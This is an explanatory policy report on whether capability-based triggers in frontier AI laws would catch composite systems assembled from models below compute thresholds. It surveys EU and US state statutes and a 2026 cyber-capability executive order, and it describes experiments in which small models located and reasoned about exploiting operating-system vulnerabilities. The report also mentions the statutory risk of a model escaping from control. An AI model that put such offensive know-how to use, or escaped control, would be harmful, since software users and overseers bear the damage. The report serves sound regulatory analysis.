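# Whether capability-based triggers catch composite AI systems that compute triggers miss

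## What are compute triggers, capability triggers and composite AI systems?

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the firms that develop the most powerful general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each adopted such laws. All four rely mainly on a compute trigger, which applies the duties once the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model passes a set threshold. A capability trigger would instead apply the duties based on the result of a test, such as whether a model can break into a computer network without help. The choice of trigger matters for composite AI systems, which are assembled from one or more models together with tools, memory or control software. A composite system may do things that none of its models can do alone, even though each model stays below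 the legal threshold.

### Training compute and how to count it

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A developer trains it by running data through it on thousands of specialised chips and repeatedly adjusting the parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Institute for Law & AI's article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's rating in operations per second would then be the car's speed.

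According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^26. Real runs take longer because chips seldom work at their full rating. The paper estimates that renting the hardware would cost roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and trial runs.

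There is less agreement on which compute to count. Developers first "pre-train" a model on a huge body of data and then refine it, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples of a particular task. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, and that later refinement usually added about 1% to the total, with 14% the highest figure they knew of for a large model in 2024. Many firms also refine the same model many times, and each version would need a new count. The EU's recitals and the state statutes, by contrast, all include fine-tuning. Including it may make little difference, though. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so adding the small amount of compute they use to the total misses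 most of the gain.

### The lines now in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute trigger, which required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order. The table lists the thresholds that lawmakers have since enacted.

| Law | Line | Applies from | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
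| EU AI Act | above 10^25 FLOP | 2 August 2025 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California SB 53 | above 10^26 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | above 10^26 | 1 January 2027 | As in California, with 72 hours to report incidents |
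| Illinois SB 315 | above 10^26 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | As in New York, with a yearly independent audit of large developers |

The EU's AI Act has a category of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, but the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its capabilities. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* use a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help determine whether a model counts as general-purpose at all.

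Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm summary *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three American laws share one template. Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and has the basic duties in the table. Frontier developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year are "large frontier developers". They have heavier duties, including publishing and following a framework for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape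 from control. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's wording for these provisions almost line for line.

Few developers are above the American threshold of 10^26 operations. According to a July 2026 Mondaq comparison of the three laws, only a handful of models exceed it, with about 30 projected by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

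An earlier version of California's SB 53 also covered foundation models (broadly trained models that others can adapt to many tasks) below the compute threshold. Legislators removed them, and the committee analysis of the final bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), still includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

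### Why lawmakers chose compute

No regulator can examine every model closely, so a law needs an easy way to pick out the few that might be dangerous. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure. It is a single number that developers can calculate from the model's specifications or from records of hardware use. They can also estimate it before training begins, because large training runs cost millions of dollars and companies plan them closely. Duties such as protecting the model from theft can therefore apply during training. Outsiders can check the figure too, since a cloud provider can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also excludes universities, start-ups and small firms.

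Compute triggers make sense only if training compute is connected with danger. The connection rests on scaling laws, the regularities researchers have observed between a model's training compute and its loss, which measures the error in its predictions. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on real tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer did not intend.

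Heim and Koessler also argue from the same regularities that compute is hard to game. A developer who cuts training compute to stay below the threshold ends up with a weaker model, whereas a developer who wants a lower benchmark score might get one without weakening the model much. They limit this argument to a given architecture and training algorithm. The argument is also about making a single model, so it doesn't cover a firm that gets more out of modest models by combining them, which requires no cut in training compute.

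California's legislature wrote similar preferences into SB 53. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must advise on whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, how early a developer can know that the law applies, how simple the determination is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. Anyone who proposes a capability trigger for California will have to address all three points, and compute triggers start with an advantage on each.

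Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. Loss changes fairly smoothly with compute, but capability can arrive in jumps. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Risk also depends on much besides the model, including how many people want to misuse it and how well society can withstand an attack.

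The connection between compute and capability also weakens over time as algorithms improve. The same article cites an estimate that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a developer could match today's 10^26 model with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the American threshold and somewhat below the European one. In a 2024 critique, Hooker questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that fixed thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply mainly that compute should serve as a first filter, followed by closer examination, and they expect regulators to update the threshold. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, in the copy hosted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with capability benchmarks.

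### The four parts of a capability trigger

Heim and Koessler divide the design of any such rule into five questions: which risk to counter, which models could pose it, what to measure, what value should raise concern, and what to require above that value. If the risk is given, a capability trigger still has to specify what is tested, the test, the threshold, and the duty that applies above it.

Suppose a law required every developer to test its model on ten practice computer networks, and any developer whose model broke into five or more had to notify the government and guard the model's parameters against theft. The model is the thing tested, the ten networks are the test, five is the line, and notifying and guarding are the duty. A more cautious legislature could put the burden of proof on the developer, so that the duty applied unless the developer showed that its model could not break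 into five.

SB 53 has the same four parts: a foundation model, a count of operations, the figure 10^26 and a set of reports. Compute and capability triggers differ mainly in the test. Competent people who count a model's training operations by the same method should get about the same number, but teams that test its skill at breaking into networks may get different results. Those results depend on the harness (the software and settings used to run the model) and on elicitation (the effort made to bring out the most it can do). A capable model can fail in a poor harness, so Heim and Koessler recommend that evaluators apply fine-tuning and other enhancements before they judge what a model can do.

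Compute and capability triggers can also apply to different things. Training compute is a property of a model, so a compute trigger can apply to little else. A legislature can write a capability trigger to test either the model alone or the whole system around it.

The state laws require a large frontier developer to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its framework and assess its models against them. But the developer picks the thresholds, and the duty applies only to firms that have already crossed 10^26 operations. A capability trigger would instead use test results to determine coverage.

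### A composite system and its parts

A firm might sell bug-fixing software that customers see as a single product but that combines two models, a control program and a separate code runner. The firm licenses the first model, a language model that proposes repairs, and writes the control program itself. The control program requests twenty different repairs and sends each one to the code runner, which executes the repaired program and records what breaks. Repairs that pass go to the second model, which checks them for mistakes. If it finds one, the control program sends the criticism back to the first model and the search starts again.

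The control program is a scaffold, meaning software that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools and memory, and acts on its output. The code runner is a tool. In tool use, a model's output starts other software, such as a search engine or calculator, and the result returns to the model as new input. The twenty attempts form an ensemble, meaning several runs of one model, or several different models, whose outputs the system combines or selects among. A product can have any of these without the others. The code runner lets the model find out for certain whether a program runs, which it cannot do by itself. The ensemble gives a model that succeeds one time in ten a good chance of succeeding at least once. The scaffold keeps the work going over many rounds.

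Suppose the first component model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the second took 5 × 10^25. Together they took more than 10^26, but neither is a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois, because the definition counts the operations behind one foundation model and doesn't add up separately trained ones. Both models would exceed the EU's lower threshold. The search loop adds nothing to the count under any of the four laws, because running a trained model is inference and the laws set their thresholds by training alone. Inference across many users can eventually use far more compute than training did.

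The firm in the example trained neither model, which makes it a third-party builder. It might use the models through an online service that their developers run and can monitor. If the models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, the firm can run them on its own machines, where the developers can't monitor their use.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

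Heim and Koessler acknowledge that lawyers and engineers have no shared boundary between a model and a system. They define the model as the parameters and source code, and the system as everything beyond that, including calls to other models. By that definition, all of the repair firm's own work belongs to the system.

EU law divides responsibility at roughly this boundary. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a report on the Commission's guidance, a company that supplies a model keeps its duties for the model when another company builds a system on it, and the second company must follow the separate rules for AI systems. Those rules depend largely on the use, such as hiring or education. A builder that alters the model also becomes responsible as a model provider if the alteration uses more than a third of the original training compute,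 but writing a scaffold uses no training compute.

The American statutes do anticipate combinations. To "deploy" a frontier model includes making it available for "combination with other software", and the definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from such a combination only if the frontier model did not materially contribute to it. A frontier developer therefore has reason to think about what others will build on its model. California and New York also define an "artificial intelligence model" somewhat loosely, as a kind of "machine-based system", which could describe the repair product as a whole. But a frontier model must also be a foundation model trained on a broad data set with more than 10^26 operations, and nobody trained the assembled product. Both of its component models are below that threshold, so the repair product has no frontier developer for the state laws to bind.

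## Which composite systems do compute triggers miss?

Composite systems fall into three cases, depending on whether they include a model above 10^26 operations and, if so, whether that model's developer also assembled the system. The bug-fixing product falls outside the American laws because both of its models are below that line. If the firm replaced one of them with a model above it, the model's developer would have duties for the model, but the firm would still have none for the product. If the large model's developer had assembled the product itself, one company would have duties for the model and control everything around it.

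| Case | Who assembles the system | Component models | Who has duties under the compute trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A third-party builder | At least one above the line | The developer of the large model, but not the builder |
| B | A third-party builder or a small developer | All below the line | Nobody |
| C | A developer that the law already covers | Usually its own model above the line | That developer |

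The same system can fall into different cases in different jurisdictions. The repair product is in case B in California, New York and Illinois, but in case A in the EU, where both of its models exceed the lower compute threshold.

### Who has duties in each case

In case A, the law applies to the system only through one of its parts. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's statute as excluding companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models, including those that access the models through an API (an online connection that lets one firm's software call another firm's model).

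A draft of Illinois Senate Bill 315 provided that if an unaffiliated person modified a model, the original developer was not the frontier developer of the modified version. The unaffiliated person would have counted as a frontier developer if they independently met the definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 21 May, deleted both sentences. The deletion probably matters little for composite systems, because a scaffold does not change the model's parameters and it is doubtful that building one would create a "modified or derivative version".

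SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, came closer to covering builders. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill defined a "post-training modification" as a change to a covered model's capabilities "by any means", with fine-tuning as one example. That phrase could be read to include tools and scaffolds. But the definition applied only to models that were already covered, so it would not have helped with case B. A fine-tuned version would have counted as a separate covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

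In the EU, a builder in case A can take on the duties of the model's provider without modifying the model. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) describe a model whose developer first supplies it outside the EU and clearly rules out its distribution and use in the EU. If a builder then puts that model into a system and sells the system in the EU, the Commission treats the builder as the model's provider. The duties come from bringing the model into the EU market, so they apply even if the builder's scaffold adds nothing to what the model can do.

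Case C is the easiest for a regulator. When a company builds its own model into its own product, the European Commission applies the model rules and the system rules together, and its AI Office supervises both. In Illinois, large frontier developers must assess catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally and send a summary to the state's emergency management agency, every three months by default.

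Even case C has a gap. The state laws require frameworks and transparency reports for frontier models, so a covered developer that assembled a product entirely from its smaller models would have few duties for that product. Illinois encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving models below the compute threshold but does not require it.

### Does any law add up the parts?

Suppose a firm builds a system from five language models, each trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Together they took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 1.5 times the American threshold. None of the five is a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois, so the system is in case B there. In the EU, each model is at three times the threshold, so each developer has duties for its own model and the system is in case A.

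The American result follows from the definitions, each of which counts compute for a single model over time. The New York State Senate's text counts a model's original training run and only later modifications of that "preceding foundation model". The law firms Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describe the California and Illinois counts in much the same way. The three legislatures add up revenue across a developer's affiliates but wrote no similar rule for compute.

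The European Commission's guidelines go further, but only for merged models. If a developer combines several models into one by averaging their parameters, it must count the compute used to train each original. Five models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP each would count as 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP if merged, but would be counted separately if a scaffold called them one after another. The total therefore depends on whether the parameters are stored as one set or several, which may have little to do with what the finished product can do.

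Distillation creates a related problem. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model, which gives the student some of the parent's abilities. Under the same guidelines, the student's developer must count the compute spent on generating non-public training data, including samples it later discards, but not the compute that trained the parent. A distilled component can therefore owe much of its ability to a very large training run that is not included in its own total. New York's original RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the amended law dropped that provision, as the law firm Cooley reports in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

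Adding up the models' training compute would put the five-model example over the threshold, but it would be a poor general rule. Scaling laws relate the compute of one training run to the performance of one model, so they give no reason to expect five models in a shared scaffold to perform like a single model trained with the combined compute. Under this rule, a travel website that used a different model for each of five languages would pass 10^26 without being any more dangerous. A system that called one model a thousand times would stay at that model's 3 × 10^25, however much the repeated calls improved its performance.

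Builders would also have to know the training compute of models they did not train. The European Commission already anticipates this problem for firms that modify a model. If a firm can neither learn nor estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold as its reference point.

### Small models and the Mythos vulnerabilities

The gap in case B matters only if systems built from small models can do something dangerous. The best-known evidence comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in widely used software. Stanislav Fort responded the same month, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, that much smaller models could recover much of the same analysis.

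Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a start-up whose AI system finds and repairs software flaws. He argues that the advantage in this work comes from the system around the model, which is also what AISLE offers. Customers would have less reason to hire the company if they thought Mythos was irreplaceable.

AISLE took two flaws that Anthropic had publicised and extracted the code containing each one. It gave the code to each of eight models in a single request, with no tools and no way to run code. One flaw, which had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years, was a buffer overflow, in which a program copies more incoming data than the memory set aside can hold. AISLE's prompt explained what the code was for and which value came from the network. All eight models found this flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and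 cost $0.11 per million tokens (fragments of text).

The other flaw was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a related operating system. To find it, a model had to identify that certain numbers wrap around when they grow too large and that the program then compares them incorrectly. One of eight models recovered the full chain of reasoning, and another recovered part.

After Fort published these results, a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when he showed it the repaired FreeBSD code. AISLE repeated the check on most of its models, usually three times each. The table gives those results beside AISLE's grades for the OpenBSD answers.

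| Model | Correctly called the repaired FreeBSD code safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 runs | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 | A- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 | B- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | no result | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 | F |

In 13 of the 19 runs on repaired code, the model reported a flaw that was no longer there. All 19 runs concern one function, so they can't establish a general error rate, but even a much lower rate would cause trouble. If a scanner examined 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and found all ten but wrongly flagged a tenth of the others, its users would have to pick ten real flaws out of 1,009 reports. Fort takes the false alarms as further support for his thesis, on the grounds that a good system would filter them out. That may be right,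 but the experiment did not include such a filter.

An even bigger problem for Fort's argument is that AISLE had already narrowed the search. A real attacker or defender starts with a whole codebase and has to work out where to look. AISLE did that work for the models, and in its OpenBSD prompt it also told them to consider the wraparound. Fort accepts that the scores are an upper bound on what the models would achieve unaided, but replies that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search automatically. AISLE later reported finding the FreeBSD flaw again with a scaffold and cheap models such as GPT-5.4 Nano, but it did not claim the same for the OpenBSD flaw.

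Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning software, got much worse results without the hints. It put open-weight and frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in a general-purpose coding scaffold with tools and directed them to the files containing the two flaws. None of the models found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep also pointed out the function. Simply adding a scaffold therefore does not make up for a weaker model. AISLE's prompts contained much expert knowledge, and a builder would have to supply something equivalent.

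Finding a flaw is also less dangerous than being able to use it. AISLE told the models which of the system's defences were missing and asked how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They generally suggested a sound approach. The hard part was fitting in the attack code. Mythos's code took up more than 1,000 bytes, but the flaw left room for about 304, so Mythos delivered it in 15 separate requests. None of the smaller models suggested this. Some proposed other ways round the limit, but AISLE did not test them. Fort places the likely boundary between reasoning about an attack and inventing a new way to deliver one. He expects tools and repeated attempts to narrow the difference.

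The experiment supports the claim that some small models can recognise a serious flaw once something else has found the right place to look. The models worked alone, and AISLE's staff did by hand what the rest of a composite system would have to do. The experiment therefore tested possible components for case B but did not measure what a finished system could do.

### Which models does AISLE's own system use?

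AISLE's working product is a composite system, so its record should be better evidence. *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, a later post by Fort, claims more than 200 CVEs (public identifiers for confirmed vulnerabilities) for AISLE. It credits AISLE with 20 of the 23 previously unknown flaws disclosed in three releases of OpenSSL, the encryption software behind much of the web. In the last of those releases, in April 2026, AISLE was credited with five flaws and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had also reported. For FreeBSD, the count was three each, and AISLE found its three after Anthropic's showcase flaw had been fixed.

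These numbers are stronger evidence than the April experiment because the software's maintainers confirmed the flaws. But they aren't a controlled comparison with Mythos, since nobody outside the two companies knows how much time and money each spent on the same code, and Fort concedes that Anthropic may not have searched all of OpenSSL. A count of confirmed flaws also leaves out false reports and the human labour involved. Fort does not claim to match Mythos at writing exploits.

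Whether a compute trigger would apply depends on which models AISLE used, and AISLE has said little about that. Fort's later post refers only to "widely available or open-source-derived models", some of which can run on a customer's own hardware. In the April post, Fort wrote that AISLE had used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and that the strongest one varied by task. Neither post names the production models or gives their training compute. Widely available models can be very large, so some of the 200 discoveries may belong to case A and others to case B, but the posts don't give enough information to separate them.

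The models in the April experiment are easier to place. The European Commission gives a rule of thumb for estimating a language model's training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula 6PD, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The largest data set in the Commission's worked examples has 36 trillion tokens. If Qwen3 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, were trained on that much data, its training compute would be 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13), or about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Counting only those 37 billion, the same amount of data would give about 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

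On these assumptions, both models are below the EU threshold and far below the American one. To reach 10^26 under the same formula, DeepSeek R1 would need about 450 trillion tokens and Qwen3 32B about 520 trillion. The estimates are rough because they assume the amount of data and leave out later refinement. Fort gives no size for Codestral or Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so the formula can't be used to estimate their compute. But at least some of the models that found the FreeBSD flaw could be parts of a case B system in all four jurisdictions.

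### How much can combining models add?

Repetition alone can greatly improve a system's success rate when attempts are independent and the system can recognise a success. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If each of the repair product's 20 attempts has a one in ten chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The code runner then picks out a repair that works.

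Combining models is attractive because different models can make different mistakes, but the gain depends on a component that can tell good answers from bad ones. In AISLE's test on repaired code, GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 each gave the wrong answer in all three runs, so a vote among those nine answers would have been unanimously wrong. Adding GPT-OSS-120b, which was right every time, would have helped only if the system could tell which model to trust. On another AISLE test, which asked whether a short piece of harmless code was vulnerable, GPT-OSS-120b was wrong and the other three were right.

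*Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) describes eight ways of arranging such components and reports tests of combinations on three tasks: detecting objects in images, answering questions and solving mathematical problems. One arrangement, the cascade, gives each problem to a cheap model first and calls a stronger one only if the answer looks inadequate. This can save a lot of money because many problems are easy. On a commonly used set of school mathematics problems, a model with about 3 billion parameters solved 78%, and the models needed for the rest cost up to a hundred times as much per question.

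Across the three tasks, the combinations came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the accuracy of single large models but did not exceed it, while cutting cost by up to 71% and delay by up to 60%. Gravara and colleagues were trying to save time and money, so their results are limited evidence of how far a builder could push capability by spending more. A cascade whose strongest model is above the compute line belongs to case A, not case B, even when small models answer most of the questions.

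Johan Land's system, an example of case A, scored 72.9% in February 2026 on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. Measuring the scaffold's contribution would require subtracting the score of the system's best component model, run alone under the same conditions. The benchmark also does not measure danger, since a system could become much better at these puzzles without becoming any better at breaking into networks or helping someone make a weapon.

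A direct test of danger would give the same model the same hazardous tasks twice, once alone and once in a scaffold, and would be run by an evaluator with no product to sell. None of the experiments above has that design. AISLE ran its small models without a scaffold, Semgrep ran its models inside one, and the two companies gave their models different amounts of help. The difference between their results therefore can't be used to estimate what a scaffold adds.

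### Small models are improving anyway

Case B may grow even if scaffolds add only a little, because the models below the line keep getting better. In *Small models, big threats*, a position paper from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) used benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models to show that the model size needed to average 35% across six tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge fell roughly tenfold in about a year. Puri argues that tools and agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, are part of the reason advanced abilities have spread to small models. But the benchmark results are for individual models, and Puri notes that developers may have tuned some of them to do well on such tests.

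Puri also estimated the computing power needed to run historical campaigns of disinformation, targeted fraud, voice cloning and fake images with models of under 30 billion parameters. Ten Nvidia V100s, older chips that together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would exceed the highest estimate for every campaign. Puri acknowledges that it is "not totally proven" that models of this size can do the work well enough, although one study he cites found that models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. Most of these harms would also be too small to meet the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk.

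Puri's measurements suggest that if compute thresholds were lowered to catch small models, a rule based on compute alone would burden a great deal of harmless work before it reached the misuse he describes. He measured the compute needed for some ordinary tasks, including recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and filtering spam. Every task needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. His figures don't translate directly into a new legal threshold, because they measure the compute used to carry out a task, whereas the frontier laws count the compute used to train a model.

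## Which laws and proposals use measured capability as a trigger?

None of the four frontier laws uses test results as its only trigger. Measured capability plays a larger part in a presidential order that developers don't have to follow, in the EU's power to designate models below its compute threshold, and in AI companies' own safety frameworks. Reformers have also proposed capability-based definitions. These instruments differ in what evaluators test, who runs the tests and when, where the threshold is, and what happens to a developer whose model crosses it.

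### Executive Order 14409

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of the "advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach that level after consulting the national cyber director and other officials. The definition has no minimum for training compute or revenue, so a small firm's model trained with 10^24 FLOP could qualify if it was good enough at breaking into computers.

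A developer can ask for an assessment while a model is still under development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these organisations together, partly to let them strengthen the security of critical infrastructure before the model's public release. Because the government's access period comes before the partners' access, it may end some time before the public release.

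All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out reading its provisions as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. A developer that doesn't ask for an assessment doesn't have to hand anything over under the order, so before release the NSA can normally assess only models that developers choose to submit. The order also refers to "AI models" throughout, so it is unclear how the NSA would treat a composite system.

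Designation could still have consequences outside the order. The law firm Wilson Sonsini considers a model singled out for its cyber skill a strong candidate for export controls, and notes that the president can already demand information from companies under existing powers. AI policy consultant De Mooy suggests in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the companies cooperated because resisting would have hurt them more. In the eight weeks officials spent writing the framework, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks.

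### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to finish the framework, and in early August the White House said it was done. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was unclassified, but the White House declined to publish it, even though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson said the government would not "broadcast" documents to everyone just because they were unclassified.

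The results are equally private. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor a developer has to publish a review or say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews. According to its page on the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the framework covers certain models whose developers do not release their code. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses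 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that, in a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 60 pages it had found. They include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July. The grounds for withholding that document included the national security exemption, which protects classified information. This appears to conflict with August reports that the framework was unclassified, unless officials have classified it since. Another 28 records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, concern trusted partners cleared for early access to "a covered model". If that description is accurate, the government was treating at least one model as covered before it had finished the framework.

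Critics mostly accept that some of the process must stay secret. De Mooy would let the government hide its tests but wants it to publish the standard of evidence and the kinds of capability that lead to designation. She compares this with export controls on encryption, under which the government published the key length that triggered control but kept its assessment methods classified. She also wants a right of appeal, and release by default when the time for a review runs out. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers see little scope at present for a developer to challenge a designation, because the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities" and lets the government share its assessments only "as appropriate". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside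 can catch an error.

A Semafor columnist partly defends the secrecy, arguing that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. In the columnist's view, the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new methods of attack and defence, which it would reasonably want to keep private. Keeping the test questions secret also stops developers from training their models on them. These are good reasons for an intelligence programme to be secret, but they are less persuasive for a law that imposes duties, because a developer has to be able to work out whether the law applies to it.

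Secrecy also makes it impossible to check which models the order covers. According to Semafor, Politico reported that the reviews would cover only top-tier products from American developers and exempt cheaper AI software. The order's definition doesn't require that limit, but if officials apply it, cheap component models would not be assessed even though the order has no compute threshold.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who implemented the order, lost his post in November to Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. In September six technology companies had signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls and audits, which the law firm Crowell & Moring summarises in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord applies to companies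 because they signed it, regardless of how their models score on tests. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that in December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027.

### The EU's definition and its designation power

The EU AI Act uses capability as a legal trigger and training compute mainly as a proxy for it. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if an evaluation with suitable tools, including benchmarks, shows such capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates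 a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that crossing the EU's compute threshold is sufficient but not necessary for coverage, whereas crossing the one in President Biden's executive order was both.

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, as Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Article 52 requires the developer to supply well-supported arguments that the model is an exception. If the Commission rejects them, the model keeps its status.

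Below the line, the Commission has to make the case. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and must consider the seven criteria in the Act's Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to
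- reach in the EU market, presumed to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Only the fifth of these criteria depends on how a model performs in tests. The Annex doesn't assign weights or passing scores, so a small developer can't calculate whether its own model qualifies. However, the Commission can respond to models that the Act's drafters didn't foresee, and Article 51(3) lets it amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks as technology changes.

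The EU's capability threshold rises as the best models improve, because it refers to "the most advanced" models. This keeps the group of covered models small, but it can leave out models whose risks have not shrunk. Suppose the best models of 2026 can break into a hospital network, and a much smaller model can do the same in 2028. If the best models have improved greatly by then, the smaller model will not match them, even though the hospital may be no better defended. The small components of a composite system are especially likely to be left out this way.

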